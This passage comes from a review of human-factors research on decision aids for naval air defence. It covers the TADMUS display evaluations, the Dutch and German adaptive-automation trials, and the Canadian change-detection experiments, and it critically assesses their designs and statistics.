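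A later baseline test used six pairs of officers, each pair acting as commanding officer and tactical action officer, while Navy staff played the other four posts. Each pair worked through four scenarios of about 25 minutes, each with 11 to 14 suspicious contacts. Hutchins and colleagues counted an error as tactically significant if it could cost lives or cause serious political embarrassment. The average was 14 such errors, ranging from nine to 22. The officers carried out only half of the actions required by their rules of engagement, the orders on when to warn or fire. Most of the errors were omissions, such as doing nothing when an aircraft had come close enough to launch its weapon, but some were improper actions. Of the errors that the researchers attributed to lost situation awareness, 29% were improper warnings, mostly to aircraft still inside their own country's airspace.

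Many of the mistakes came from the limits of memory. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996), in *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) Decision Support System*, describe officers confusing track 7003 with track 7033, remembering a climbing aircraft as descending, and thinking they had warned one track when they had warned another. The consoles of the time made these mistakes likely because, as on the Vincennes, officers had to remember an aircraft's earlier altitude to notice a change, sometimes while checking three or four tracks within a minute.

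Other mistakes were biases of judgement. Officers kept their first assessment of a track through the whole scenario, whatever they learned later. They also judged tracks by information about something else, such as old intelligence, a similar aircraft or an earlier event. The researchers built the scenarios to be stressful and ambiguous, so the error counts show which mistakes officers make under heavy load but not how often they make them on an ordinary watch.

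### What the display showed

The first version was a single extra screen beside the normal consoles. The designers tiled its windows so that none could cover another. Each window was meant to prevent a type of error seen in the simulator tests.

The track profile showed an aircraft from the side, with its altitude plotted against its distance from the ship. When an officer selected an aircraft, the window replayed its path and drew the ranges of the ship's weapons and of any weapons the aircraft might carry. The officer could see whether the aircraft was climbing, whether it could hit the ship and whether the ship could hit it, without having to remember or subtract anything. A text window next to it, the track summary, gave the aircraft's course, speed and altitude as labelled numbers. In the second version, the designers added an arrow to show whether altitude was rising, steady or falling,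 which is close to what Admiral Crowe had asked for after the Vincennes.

The response manager was meant to keep officers from forgetting actions. It showed the ship's planned responses, such as warning, jamming or readying a weapon, as horizontal bars on a distance scale. Each bar ran from the earliest useful point for that action to the latest. A moving pointer marked the aircraft's position, so an officer could see, for example, that the time for a warning had begun and would soon run out.

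The designers built a window called "basis for assessment" to counter officers' habit of clinging to a first impression. The officer picked one of three hypotheses, that the track was a threat, not a threat or unknown, and the window listed the evidence for it, the evidence against it and the assumptions the officer would have to accept to believe it. To treat an aircraft as a threat, for example, the officer might have to assume that it was carrying a weapon. Seeing this assumption written down could prompt the officer to send a friendly aircraft to look. The hypotheses were fixed in advance, however, so the window could not show an explanation that its designers had not thought of.

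The track priority list ranked the most important tracks and showed the next action due on each, along with the latest alert. It was meant to keep officers from focusing on one aircraft and overlooking another. In the second version, the list became a row of buttons with the most urgent track on the left. The buttons moved when the order changed, which drew attention to the change.

The "Comparison to norms" window used coloured squares to show whether each known fact about a track, such as its speed or radar emissions, fitted the typical values for a threat. Of all the windows, it followed most directly from the finding that officers match features, but the officers neither liked it nor used it as intended, and the designers dropped it from the second version. Morrison and colleagues do not explain the dislike, but they note that officers judge a track in the context of other tracks and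 events, which a row of squares about one aircraft leaves out. Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison, in *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, report that officers did like being able to slide the cursor over a square to read the details of an aircraft's radar, because it saved them a call to the electronic warfare operator.

### Supporting decisions without automating them

The designers wanted the system to support decisions while leaving as many of them as possible to the officers. They relied on a distinction from human factors research between command displays, which show a person what to do, and status displays, which show the situation and so the reasons for acting. An officer who sees on a status display that an aircraft is descending inside weapon range already has the reason to fire a missile, whereas an officer whose command display reads "engage" has to work out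 why before firing.

In 1993, Hutchins and Kowalski planned for the decision support system to filter out background traffic and show only potential threats. By 1996, the designers had decided that it should not filter data at all. Officers who tried early versions had said they wanted the raw data before deciding to fire.

Besides displaying data, the system ranked the tracks, labelled each one as a threat or not, and prompted officers when an action was due. In terms of Parasuraman and colleagues' four functions, it automated much of the analysis, a little of the choice of action and none of the execution. Officers who tested it often asked for a way to override its priorities and threat assessments. No published part of the TADMUS evaluations examines what officers did when the system ranked a dangerous track too low or labelled a harmless one a threat. The studies therefore show how officers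 performed with useful information on the screen, but not whether they could catch the system's mistakes.

### The 1996 evaluation

Eight expert teams tested the first version in the simulated operations room. Each team played two scenarios with the system and two without, and the researchers varied the order so that practice would not favour either condition. This is a strong design for a small study because it compares each team with itself. But the system was added to the normal displays, so teams had an extra screen when they used it, and the researchers lacked the resources to test its windows one by one.

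Once a minute, naval experts noted whether each commanding officer and tactical action officer was attending to the decision support system, and on average the officers were doing so in 66% of these samples. Commanding officers used it slightly more, mostly to follow individual tracks, pending responses and priorities, while tactical action officers used it more for exact figures and sensor data.

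In *Eye Tracking in Tactical Decision Making Environments*, Morrison, Marshall and colleagues (1997) recorded seven officers, who looked at the screen about 5.5 times a minute. An average look lasted less than three seconds, so they spent at most 16 or 17 seconds of each minute looking at it. This suggests that the 66% from the 1996 study does not measure the share of time officers spent looking at the screen. The observers in that study probably counted an officer as attending if he was working with the system around the moment of the sample. The eye-tracking results are preliminary, and the officers differed greatly from one another, particularly under heavy load.

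At set points in each scenario, the researchers asked the teams which tracks concerned them most and compared the answers with those of five independent experts. With the system, the teams named significantly more of the critical contacts early and midway through the scenario, but there was no real difference by the late check, perhaps because the dangerous tracks had become obvious. The early advantage still matters because a team that spots a threat sooner has more ways to respond.

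The teams were also significantly more likely to take defensive measures in time against imminent threats. They warned or illuminated about as many tracks as before, although Morrison and colleagues had predicted that better-informed teams would put off such provocative steps. After seeing this result, they suggested that warnings might be a poor measure of performance in coastal waters, where a commander who understands the situation may prefer to wait. If so, the result on warnings is not evidence for or against the system.

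The results on talk are less clear because the paper's abstract and body are inconsistent. In the abstract, the researchers report significantly fewer communications to clarify the situation. In the body, they report that the rate of talk fell generally and that two kinds of message became less frequent, those passing on sensor data and those linking one piece of data with another. They found no difference in the other categories, including clarification. The safer conclusion is that the teams spent less time reading data aloud to one another, and that the effect on clarifying talk is uncertain.

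The breakdown by topic is more persuasive. About a fifth of all messages were clarifications. With the system, clarifications about speed and altitude, radar emissions and the general tactical picture became less common, but those about where a track was on the map or how it had responded to a warning did not. The first version of the system displayed the first group of information but not the second, so clarifications became less common where the screen could replace them. In an example from Hutchins and colleagues, a commanding officer heard the tactical action officer order a warning, looked at the plot of the aircraft's path and saw the reason without having to ask.

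The test for sensor-data messages has 15 degrees of freedom, which implies 16 independent units, but only eight teams took part. Two runs by one team, or two officers in it, are not fully independent, so counting them separately makes results look somewhat stronger than they are.

The officers liked the system, rating its usefulness 5.97 out of 7 and its ease of use 4.16 out of 5, with lower marks for the windows that were mostly text. The researchers concluded that it had contributed to greater confidence and lower workload, but the paper contains no workload ratings.

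### The final experiment

The Orlando group had meanwhile developed training in teamwork and decision-making, and the programme ended by combining this training with the decision support system. Johnston, Fiore and colleagues (2002), in *Application of Cognitive Load Theory to Developing a Measure of Team Decision*, tested 16 six-person teams made up of 96 naval lieutenants on a training course, who had served an average of 9.6 years. Eight teams received both the training and the system, and eight received neither. Every team played the same four 30-minute scenarios set in the Arabian Gulf.

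The trained teams scored significantly higher on exchanging information, communicating clearly and showing initiative. They also scored higher on a fourth aspect of teamwork, backing each other up, but that difference just missed significance. The rater did not know which teams had been trained.

The design cannot show which of several differences between the teams caused the improvement. The trained teams attended for two days and the comparison teams for one. The trained teams took a two-and-a-half-hour computer course on decision-making, then learned and practised reviewing their own teamwork. They replayed their practice scenarios on the display during these reviews, which made it part of the training. The commanding officer and tactical action officer each had a copy of the system in the trained teams but shared one console in the comparison teams.

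The researchers could not assign teams at random because they had to fit the study around the officers' course. They tried to balance the mix of specialists between the two groups, but they could not rule out other differences. A full design would have had four groups, which would have received the training alone, the system alone, both or neither.

*Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, a June 1999 plan by Johnston, Paris and Smith, mentions five teams that had used the system without the training in 1998. These teams served mainly to refine the procedure, but the researchers also intended to compare their teamwork with that of the other two groups. The paper on the final experiment does not mention them. Even if their results had been reported, five teams tested a year earlier would have been a weak comparison.

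### The team decision efficiency score

Johnston and colleagues also wanted a single number that would show whether a team performed well without exhausting itself. They borrowed one from education research, where it measures how much students learn for the effort they put in. For each officer:

E = (z_performance − z_workload) ÷ √2

A z-score is the number of standard deviations a result is above or below the average. Converting both measures to z-scores puts them on a common scale, so that one can be subtracted from the other. On a graph of performance against workload, E is the distance from the diagonal line where the two are equal, which is where the √2 comes from. Performance is the whole team's score for detecting aircraft and responding to them. Workload is the officer's own rating on five of the six NASA-TLX scales. The researchers left out the sixth, on which people rate their own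 performance, and so avoided the scoring problem that affected the Swedish study.

Suppose teams average 60 points for performance with a standard deviation of 10, and officers' workload ratings average 50 with a standard deviation of 20. One team scores 70, so all six of its members have a performance z-score of +1. Its electronic warfare supervisor rates the workload at 40, a z-score of −0.5, which gives an efficiency of (1 + 0.5) ÷ 1.41 = 1.06. Its tactical action officer rates the workload at 70, a z-score of +1, which gives an efficiency of (1 − 1) ÷ 1.41 = 0.

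A score of zero is hard to interpret. This tactical action officer, whose team did well, found the work hard, but an officer whose team did poorly and who found the work easy (−1 on both measures) would get the same score. A navy would want to distinguish these two cases.

The researchers averaged the scores separately for the two commanders, who had the system in the trained teams, and for the four supporting members, who never had it.

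| Group | Commanders (two per team) | Supporting members (four per team) |
|---|---|---|
| Training and system | 0.199 | −0.049 |
| Neither | −0.315 | 0.081 |

The pattern was statistically significant, and Johnston and colleagues conclude that the system affected those who used it. The conclusion has some logic, since all six team members had the training and only two had the display. But all six share one performance score, so performance cancels out in any comparison within a team. The differences between the two columns therefore come entirely from workload, and multiplying them by √2 converts them back to standard deviations of workload. Without the training and the system, commanders reported a workload about 0.56 standard deviations higher than their supporting members did, and with them, about 0.35 lower.

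The workload result fits the idea that the display took some of the load off commanders, but it could also mean that training in decision-making helps most the people who make the decisions, or that sharing a console is tiring. It does not show whether the teams performed better. If each of the six members counts equally, the average efficiency is about 0.03 for the trained teams and −0.05 for the others, which is a small gap. The researchers made the gap look larger by giving the two commanders, as a group, the same weight as the four supporting members. They also treated the two groups as independent, although both carry the same team performance score.

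The timing results also deserve caution. The performance index scored correct actions taken on time separately from those taken late. On the on-time scores, the two groups hardly differed in efficiency (0.012 for the trained teams and −0.054 for the others). The gap was in the late scores (0.138 and −0.180), and it was widest for late planning and execution, which covers steps such as warning an aircraft or covering it with weapons. Johnston and colleagues suggest that the trained teams worked more deliberately and accurately. The trained teams may instead have eventually taken steps that the others left out. That would be an improvement, but in air defence a correct step taken late can be useless. The evidence for the late gap is also thin, because the difference was significant only on a one-sided test and would narrowly miss significance on a two-sided one. The paper does not report average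 performance and workload separately, so readers cannot check which of them differed between the groups.

### What became of the design

The second version incorporated the officers' comments from 1996, ran on two touch screens and included its own map. The priority list grew from ten tracks to 18, and alerts showed their age in minutes instead of the time they occurred. Schmorrow (1998), in *A Benchmark Usability Study of the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, tested how easy the system was to use. It missed its targets of participants completing 90% of their tasks and rating it at least "somewhat easy". It met the target for satisfaction, and every participant enjoyed working with it. Whether people like an aid is evidently a poor guide to whether they can operate it, which also weakens the favourable ratings from 1996.

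The system was also weak at helping officers question their own judgement. In the eye-tracking study, one tactical action officer answered questions using still images of the first version's screen. When asked why his assessment of a track might be wrong, he searched almost the whole display, including windows that experts had not expected him to need. The researchers took this as a sign that the design might not support critical thinking as well as it could. The evidence comes from one officer and five trials, but it concerns the kind of reasoning that might have saved the airliner in 1988. In their book chapter *Implications of Decision Making Research for Decision Support and Displays*, Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1998) wrote that significant work remained on how to design such systems and train people to use them.

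The final experiment may not have used the improved version. Johnston and colleagues' description of the display still includes the comparison to norms, which the designers had already dropped. Schmorrow wrote that the Navy planned a formal test aboard a ship in 1999.

According to the 1999 plan by Johnston and colleagues, the Navy was transferring the system's display components to the Multi-Modal Watchstation, a new operations-room console meant to let a smaller team do the work of air defence. The watchstation project also took over TADMUS's scenarios and its measures of teamwork and performance, and its researchers intended to compare fully staffed teams on existing consoles with smaller teams on the new one. TADMUS had given two commanders an extra screen while the rest of the team stayed in place to supply and check information. Its experiments had not tested whether similar displays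 could make up for having fewer people, as they would need to on the watchstation.

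## Automation that adapts to the operator's workload: Dutch and German experiments

Dutch researchers were also asking how fewer people could run an operations room, partly because of cost. In *An Advanced Information Management Support System to Improve the Decision Making Process* (2000), Maas and Wynia of the Dutch research organisation TNO noted that personnel could account for almost 40% of a warship's lifetime cost. They interviewed naval officers and watched command teams in training. The worst bottleneck was time, because officers spent so long collecting and filtering information that they had too little time left to interpret it.

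Arciszewski, De Greef and Van Delft (2009), in *Adaptive Automation in a Naval Combat Management System*, describe two risks: a smaller crew is more easily overloaded in busy periods, and in quiet ones people with little to do may stop following the situation. Adaptive automation is meant to deal with both by taking over more work when the operator is overloaded and giving it back when things calm down.

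### Two views of every track

The TNO design divides work by track, so the officer can identify one aircraft while the machine identifies another. A conventional design might give the whole task of identification to either the officer or the machine. *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control*, by De Greef and Arciszewski, explains how the division by track works.

The software stores both the operator's and the machine's assessment of what each track is and whether it is friendly, neutral or hostile. The combat management system keeps calculating the machine's assessment even while the operator is working on the same track, and the software alerts the operator when the two differ significantly. For example, if an officer has labelled an aircraft neutral and it then leaves its air lane and descends towards the ship, the machine changes its own label to suspect, and the software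 alerts the officer that the earlier judgement may be out of date.

Four levels of authority determine what the machine may do with its answer:

| Level | What the machine does |
|---|---|
| Advice | Shows its answer when the operator asks for it |
| Consent | Also alerts the operator when the two records differ |
| Veto | Acts on its own answer and tells the operator, who can intervene |
| System | Acts on its own answer without involving the operator |

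The automation then adapts by moving tracks from one level to another, separately for each task. The scheme also suits working agreements, in which people decide before a watch what the machine may take over and when. A crew might agree, for instance, that the machine may identify airliners that stay in their lanes, may only advise on unknown aircraft and may never fire. Aegis's Auto-Special setting is an existing rule of this kind. De Greef and Arciszewski focus on when work should move and do not describe how a crew would negotiate such limits.

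A second record, kept by the machine, helps only if it can be right when the crew's is wrong. Aboard the Vincennes, a record showing a Mode III reply and a steady climb would have conflicted with the crew's identification of the aircraft as an F-14, and a signal might have made someone check. Aboard the Gettysburg, the machine would have used the same failing identification system as the crew, so both records might well have contained the same mistake.

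### When the machine steps in

De Greef and Arciszewski reject having operators trigger the automation with a button, because someone who is already overloaded would probably neglect the extra task. They also avoid physiological measures, because the body reacts to load with a delay and an officer with a racing heart may be working hard and coping well.

Their design has two triggers. One, local aiding, is a backup for a single track that the operator has missed or put off. It starts when the track reaches a critical range before the operator has taken the necessary action, for example when an aircraft is still unidentified at the identification safety range, or when the crew has not engaged a missile at a set distance. The designers use range as a measure of the time left. An aircraft at 480 knots covers eight nautical miles a minute, so moving the limit out by eight miles gives the crew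 one more minute.

Global aiding responds to a general overload by taking over the tasks that the operator can give up with the least harm to situation awareness. It needs some estimate of how busy the operator is. De Greef and Arciszewski (2007), in *A Closed-Loop Adaptive System for Command and Control*, first tried reaction time, using recordings from an earlier workstation test with eight Dutch warfare officers. One officer took an average of 32.9 seconds to acknowledge a signal, with a standard error of three seconds, so aiding would have started whenever a response took longer than 35.9 seconds. In one scenario the officer exceeded this limit on seven of 21 signals. No signals arrived for more than seven minutes in the middle of that scenario, so the trigger would have had nothing to measure during that time. Five signals then arrived within seven seconds at the end.

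The limit is also statistically flawed because it uses the standard error, which measures how precisely the researchers know the average and so shrinks as they collect more data. With enough recordings, the limit would fall almost to the average, and nearly every slower-than-average answer would count as a sign of overload. A limit based on the standard deviation, which measures how much single answers vary, would not have this problem.

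The later design adds two further sources of evidence. One is the gap between the two records. If the number of tracks on which operator and machine disagree keeps growing, the operator is probably falling behind. The other is a model of the load that the situation imposes, adapted from work by the Dutch researcher Mark Neerincx. The model has three factors:

- Time occupied is the share of the available time that the work fills. A common rule of thumb is that it should not exceed 70 to 80%. The designers estimate it from the total number of tracks.
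- Task switching is the effort of turning from one job or one track to another, and it also rises with the number of tracks and tasks.
- The level of information processing is how hard the thinking is. Here the designers count the unknown, suspect and hostile tracks, because friendly and neutral ones need less thought.

The load model lets the system check whether slow answers have an obvious cause, such as 30 tracks on the screen. The 2007 paper also proposes that the software project each track's course and count how many tracks will enter the operator's sector in the next few minutes, so that help could arrive before performance drops.

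Counting disagreement as poor performance makes sense only if the machine is usually right. An officer who correctly overrules a faulty classification on several tracks would look overloaded, and the system might then hand more tracks to the faulty software. With a trigger like this, a Patriot operator's doubts in 2003 would have counted as evidence of strain.

### Students test the load model

De Greef and Arciszewski report two experiments on whether these indicators follow workload. In the first, 18 university students worked at a simplified combat management workstation, where they classified and identified every aircraft and ship within 38 nautical miles and engaged any that dived at their own ship. The three scenarios contained nine, 19 and 34 tracks, of which one, seven and 16 behaved in a hostile way. The students rated their workload from one to five every 100 seconds, and the ratings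 rose significantly from each scenario to the next.

The result confirms that more tracks and more hostile ones feel like more work, but it can't show how much each contributes, because the researchers increased both at once. The share of hostile tracks also rose, from about a tenth to almost half. The model has to estimate whether five unknown aircraft are a heavier load than 20 friendly ones, and these scenarios don't show which is heavier.

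### The trial with Dutch naval officers

The second experiment compared an adaptive version of the system with a non-adaptive one. The participants were four warfare officers and four of their assistants from the Royal Netherlands Navy, all with several years of operational experience. They spent the first day learning to use a workstation with four touch screens and a simulated combat management system, and did the test runs on the second. Each worked alone, building a picture of the surrounding sea and air, defending the ship, steering it and directing a helicopter, while the experimenters played all the other roles. Each scenario lasted about 20 minutes. Two involved conventional air and surface warfare in a tense situation, and two involved smugglers and a possible terrorist attack.

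Performance was clearly better with the adaptive version, but ratings of workload and trust did not differ. The triggers relied mainly on performance and less on the load model, so the trial mostly tested the part of the design that reacts after an operator has slowed down. *Adaptive Automation Based on an Object-Oriented Task Model*, a 2010 article on what appears to be the same trial, reports efficiency gains of 60% overall and 65% in the more complicated, "asymmetrical" scenarios. If both kinds of scenario counted equally, the gain in the conventional ones was about 55%. A ten-point difference among eight people is weak evidence for the article's conclusion that adaptive automation helps most in the harder cases.

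The article's abstract gives the 60% without a formula, so the figure could mean quite different things. If efficiency is output divided by effort, and effort stayed the same, an officer who handled ten tracks in a given time now handles 16. If it means 60% less time per signal, the officer who needed 32.9 seconds would answer in about 13, which is two and a half times as fast. The figure is unlikely to refer to the score from the TADMUS experiment, because a percentage gain has no meaning on a scale whose zero is the group's average.

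The measures also combine the officer's work with the machine's. The researchers logged the number of tracks handled and the reaction times to signals. When the machine takes over a track, the track counts as handled and no signal about it waits for the officer, so both figures improve even if he works as before. This is a real gain for the ship if the machine's identifications are correct, but it is little evidence of how well the officer performs.

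### Better performance without lower workload

The adaptive system was built to relieve overload, yet it improved performance without reducing workload. De Greef and Arciszewski found a likely explanation in the runs without adaptation. The smuggling scenarios had a larger share of ambiguous tracks than the conventional ones. More tracks waited for a first identity, officers answered identification signals more slowly and more signals piled up, but the officers rated their workload no higher.

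The researchers concluded that the officers kept their effort sustainable by concentrating on a smaller area around the ship and letting the rest go, which increased the risk. This makes sense for people who stand eight-hour watches and don't know how long a busy period will last. One participant admitted that he should have given the maximum rating of five for much of the time, because he had not finished all his work.

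On this account, the automation mostly helps with tracks that officers would otherwise have neglected, so the ship is better protected but the officers feel as busy as before. They would not get the relief that a navy might want over a long watch. A trigger based on self-reported workload could also fail to activate the automation while unidentified contacts accumulate. De Greef and Arciszewski therefore recommend that any trigger include some measure of performance.

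The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the statistics make it appear. Only eight people took part, yet several of the tests have more than 150 degrees of freedom because the researchers treated short slices of each run as separate observations. A group this small also cannot establish that workload and trust stayed the same. The workload scale was coarse, and when a participant did not answer, the researchers assumed he was too busy and recorded the maximum.

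The officers also left more signals unanswered than their assistants did, mainly in the smuggling scenarios. The researchers attributed this to training, because assistants learn to build a complete picture and warfare officers learn to concentrate on the difficult cases. If the trigger had the same limits for both, it would classify officers as overloaded when they were doing their job properly.

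### Reading the operator's state from the body

Researchers at Fraunhofer FKIE, a German institute for communication, information processing and ergonomics, accepted much of the Dutch reasoning but kept the sensors. Their software RASMUS (Real-time Assessment of Multidimensional User State), which the psychologist Jessica Schwarz developed, first checks whether the operator has missed a time limit or made a mistake, and looks for a cause only if so. The team reasoned that people often cope with rising demands by trying harder, and that help that comes too early would interfere with this. The drawback is that the operator always gets help after a lapse, not before it.

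Participants perform a simplified naval air defence task. They identify contacts on a radar picture, enter new ones by hand, warn hostile aircraft that come close and engage those that come closer still. An eye tracker measures their pupils, and a chest strap measures their heartbeat and breathing. RASMUS diagnoses high workload when at least three of five signs are present: wide pupils, fast breathing, low variability in the time between heartbeats, many mouse clicks and many open tasks. For each bodily sign, the software compares the average of the last 30 seconds with the person's own baseline from the start of the session, and counts a departure of more than one standard deviation. It diagnoses misdirected attention when someone works on a minor task while a more important one waits. It also diagnoses fatigue from monotonous work. The researchers wrote all these rules by hand. They considered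 neural networks but noted that the networks' diagnoses would be harder to explain.

To check the workload diagnosis, the team stopped the simulation after every lapse and asked participants to rate their mental effort on a 15-point scale. In a repeat of the first such study, 15 people had 79 lapses. The published accuracy rates imply that participants rated their effort as high (above nine) in 28 cases and lower in 51. RASMUS recognised 18 of the 28 but also diagnosed high workload in 18 of the 51, so half of its high-workload diagnoses were wrong by this standard. It was right in 51 of the 79 cases (65%), the same as if it had never diagnosed high workload.

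That comparison is a little unfair, since a program that never detects overload is useless, and RASMUS did separate the two groups better than chance. People's ratings are also a doubtful standard, as the Dutch officers showed. The team's attempt to improve the rules failed, which is more discouraging. They adjusted the limits for pupils and heartbeat using data from the 12 participants in the first study, which made the diagnosis slightly more accurate on those data. On the new participants, the adjusted rules did no better than chance, a clear case of overfitting. Heartbeat variability on its own did worse than chance. When the team repeated an earlier experiment with the same people a year later, signs that had worked well for a person the first time sometimes worked poorly, so calibrating the software once for each sailor would not be enough.

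### Five kinds of help

For his doctoral thesis, *Dynamische Adaptierung der Mensch-Maschine-Interaktion auf der Basis mentaler Zustände*, Fuchs (2023) built software that chooses suitable help based on a diagnosis of the operator's mental state. He first tested five kinds of help one at a time on 24 members of the institute's staff, who each also worked for eight minutes without help.

| Help | What it does | Main result when tested alone |
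|---|---|---|
| Context-sensitive help | Labels the contacts with the most important task | No significant benefit |
| Automation | Identifies distant contacts and marks them for later checking | No significant benefit |
| Scheduling | Spreads tasks out over time | No significant benefit |
| Visual cueing | Draws an arrow from the mouse pointer to the most important contact | Shorter episodes of high workload |
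| Decluttering | Fades contacts that can wait | Shorter but more frequent episodes of misdirected attention |

None of the five significantly raised the number of tasks that people finished on time. The experiment had about 40% more tasks than a preliminary study, which increased the share of time that RASMUS diagnosed as high workload from 32% to 50%, yet participants still rated their own effort in the middle of the scale. Fuchs suspects that people avoid extreme answers or don't like to admit to strain. The Dutch explanation, that people drop some of the work to stay comfortable, would also fit, since his participants tended to neglect the laborious job of entering new contacts.

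In the second experiment, the software chose among all five kinds of help according to the diagnosis and the situation. For example, it automated only when the operator was clicking rapidly, since someone who is hardly clicking needs a different kind of support. Sixteen staff members who were new to the task worked through two 24-minute scenarios, one with help and one without, in varying order. With help, they had 24% fewer lapses and completed 17% more tasks in the right order of priority, about 20 more per scenario. Diagnosed episodes of high workload were more than two-thirds shorter. All three results were statistically significant, though the reduction in lapses only narrowly so (p = 0.044). The average duration of a lapse did not change significantly.

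The 17% comes from a score that Fuchs introduced for this experiment, which counts a task only if no more important task was overdue when the participant completed it. The change was reasonable because under the earlier method people could score better by leaving difficult tasks undone. But the arrow and labels show people which task is most important, so the new score partly measures whether they followed the pointer. The simulation fixed the priorities in advance, so the pointer was correct. At sea, software would have to work out which contact matters most and would sometimes be wrong, and neither experiment tested what people do when it points them to the wrong one. The participants were institute staff, three-quarters of whom said they were good at computer games, and none took part as a naval operator.

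### When control changes hands

Critics of adaptive automation argue that the handover can confuse the operator. Under a fixed division of labour, an officer always knows which tracks are his. If the division changes during the watch, he has to notice and remember the change, usually when he is busiest. He may leave an aircraft alone because he thinks the machine is handling it, or waste time on one the machine has already dealt with. When a track comes back to him, he has to catch up on what it did while he was not following it. The Australian submarine experiments on return to manual control examine this difficulty directly.

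The German results give this objection some support. Automation was the only one of the five kinds of help that took decisions away from the participants, and it did not measurably reduce their workload. Participants tended to take longer to enter new contacts while it was active, though this tendency was too weak to be conclusive. Fuchs suggests that they needed effort to notice what the machine had changed and to update their own picture of the situation. They also had to check each automatic identification afterwards, so some of the work was only postponed. The Dutch machine could take over a track completely, which may be one reason the Dutch trial found a larger benefit.

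In the early German tests, two of the first three users said that the help sometimes seemed to appear at random. One of them had not noticed the automatic identifications and was surprised to find them. In the later preliminary study, people found the conspicuous marks on automatically identified contacts distracting and said they felt like a punishment for being slow, so the team replaced them with a small question mark. Contacts that faded and returned too abruptly made the screen look restless, so the team made the change gradual.

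A system that reacts to its own effects risks switching back and forth. The machine takes over some tracks, the operator recovers, the machine returns the tracks and the operator falls behind again. The German software limits this by waiting for a set interval before it adapts again. Another remedy is to hand over tasks only if the benefit outweighs the burden of switching. *Dynamic Task Allocation for Human-robot Teams* (Giele, Mioch and colleagues, 2015) presents such a model for a person working with a rescue robot. It combines Neerincx's load factors, which the Dutch naval design also uses, with the effort of coordinating a new division of work.

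The Dutch trial is the only one of these studies with serving sailors, and the 2010 article reports no negative side effects. However, the trial had eight participants, who worked through 20-minute scenarios after a day of training, so only severe confusion would have shown. Workload and trust ratings would not reveal that an officer was mistaken about who was watching a track, because the mistake does not make the officer feel strained or distrustful. A question during the task, such as "who is identifying this aircraft now?", would detect the mistake, but the measures that de Greef and Arciszewski list for the trial include no such question.

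Both teams also lacked a condition in which the machine permanently did the share of the work that it otherwise took over only in busy moments. The gains might therefore come simply from having more automation, and a fixed division of work would avoid handovers. The Dutch recordings may already hold some evidence on how disruptive the handovers are. The software stored the operator's and the machine's assessments of each track every second, so researchers could measure how long the two assessments took to match again after a handover.

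## Threat evaluation aids on a simulated frigate: Canadian experiments

The Dutch and German systems did some of the operators' work, but researchers at Université Laval in Québec City have mostly tested aids that only add information to the screen, such as a list of recent changes, a timeline, or an alert when a decision looks unusual for that operator. Most participants have been students, working on a simulated frigate that a newcomer can learn to operate in under an hour.

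### The simulated frigate

In the Simulated Combat Control System, one person does a much simplified version of a tactical coordinator's job aboard a Canadian frigate. The screen has a radar picture, a list of facts about the selected aircraft and a set of buttons. The participant classifies each aircraft by counting how many of five facts are threatening: its origin, its altitude, its reply to identification friend or foe, its military radar emissions and whether it carries weapons. An aircraft with none or one is non-hostile, one with two or three is uncertain, and one with four or five is hostile. For each hostile aircraft, the participant also judges how soon it will reach the ship and fires a missile at it. Only one missile can be in the air at a time, so the order of firing matters.

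A session has 16 four-minute scenarios, each with 27 aircraft and at most ten on the screen at once. In each scenario, eight aircraft that first appear non-hostile or uncertain turn hostile, and they will hit the ship unless the participant shoots them down. The coloured dot on the radar shows only the participant's own last label, so an aircraft marked green stays green after it turns hostile. The radar shows an aircraft changing speed or direction when it turns hostile, but harmless aircraft do this too.

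The counting rule makes every decision either right or wrong, so the researchers can score all of them, which the TADMUS researchers could not do with their ambiguous aircraft. But the simulation leaves out most of the judgement in threat evaluation. The rule is easy to apply. In Vachon and Tremblay's *What Eye Tracking Can Reveal about Dynamic Decision-Making*, 20 students with no aid made 9,719 classifications, took 2.8 seconds over each on average and got 95% right. The hard part is rechecking old labels and timing missiles while new aircraft keep arriving.

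The same study bears on the German idea of inferring an operator's state from physical signs. Differences in pupil size explained about 46% of the variation in accuracy between students. But pupil size, eye movements and fixation times together explained less than 1% of the variation in whether individual decisions were right. Such measurements might help identify who is likely to make mistakes, but they would have been little help in spotting a particular wrong label.

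### A table of recent changes

People often fail to notice a change in a scene they are watching, especially if other things are moving, which psychologists call change blindness. American researchers designed CHEX (Change History EXplicit) to compensate for it in air warfare. The software detects every change in the airspace and adds it to a table beside the radar, with the time, the aircraft and what changed. Selecting a row highlights the aircraft on the radar. CHEX only gathers information and does not judge which changes matter. In its designers' tests, people whose sole task was to spot changes were faster and more accurate with CHEX than with any of four other tools.

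*Supporting dynamic change detection* (Vallières, Hodgetts and colleagues, 2016) tested the CHEX table in the full frigate task. The researchers randomly assigned 25 students to work with the table and 26 to work without it. Each student faced 128 aircraft that turned hostile over the session, and a change counted as missed if the student did nothing about the aircraft for 15 seconds. Students with the table missed 14.9% of the changes (about 19), and those without it missed 13.2% (about 17). That difference could easily be chance, and the groups did not differ reliably in speed either.

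The table hurt performance on other measures. Significantly more hostile aircraft hit the ship when students had the table. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average student with the table did worse at defending the ship than about 78% of the students without it. Students with the table also rated their mental load higher (7.2 out of 10 against 6.3), but rated time pressure similarly. Yet they hardly used the table, looking at it for 2.4% of the time (about 23 seconds in each 16-minute block) and selecting only one aircraft in eight through it.

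Vallières and colleagues also concluded from eye-tracking data that the table made students more likely to look at a change without noticing it. This finding is less secure than the one about hits on the ship. The researchers counted a student as having looked at a change whenever the aircraft's row in the table was within 50 pixels of the point of gaze. Rows are probably much closer together than that, so a single glance at the table could count as looking at several changes. On the radar itself, students with the table spent slightly less time looking at aircraft whose changes they missed (0.57 seconds against 0.67).

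### The same table with only one job to do

The researchers then removed the other tasks. Thirty-nine new students only had to press a button whenever an aircraft turned hostile, and the computer worked out each aircraft's threat level. This time, students with the table missed far fewer changes, noticed them sooner and gave lower ratings for mental load (6.0 against 7.2) and time pressure (5.1 against 6.2). They looked at the table 11.5% of the time and made an average of 46% of their selections through it. The spread around that 46% is almost as large as is mathematically possible, so some students must have made almost all their selections through the table and others almost none.

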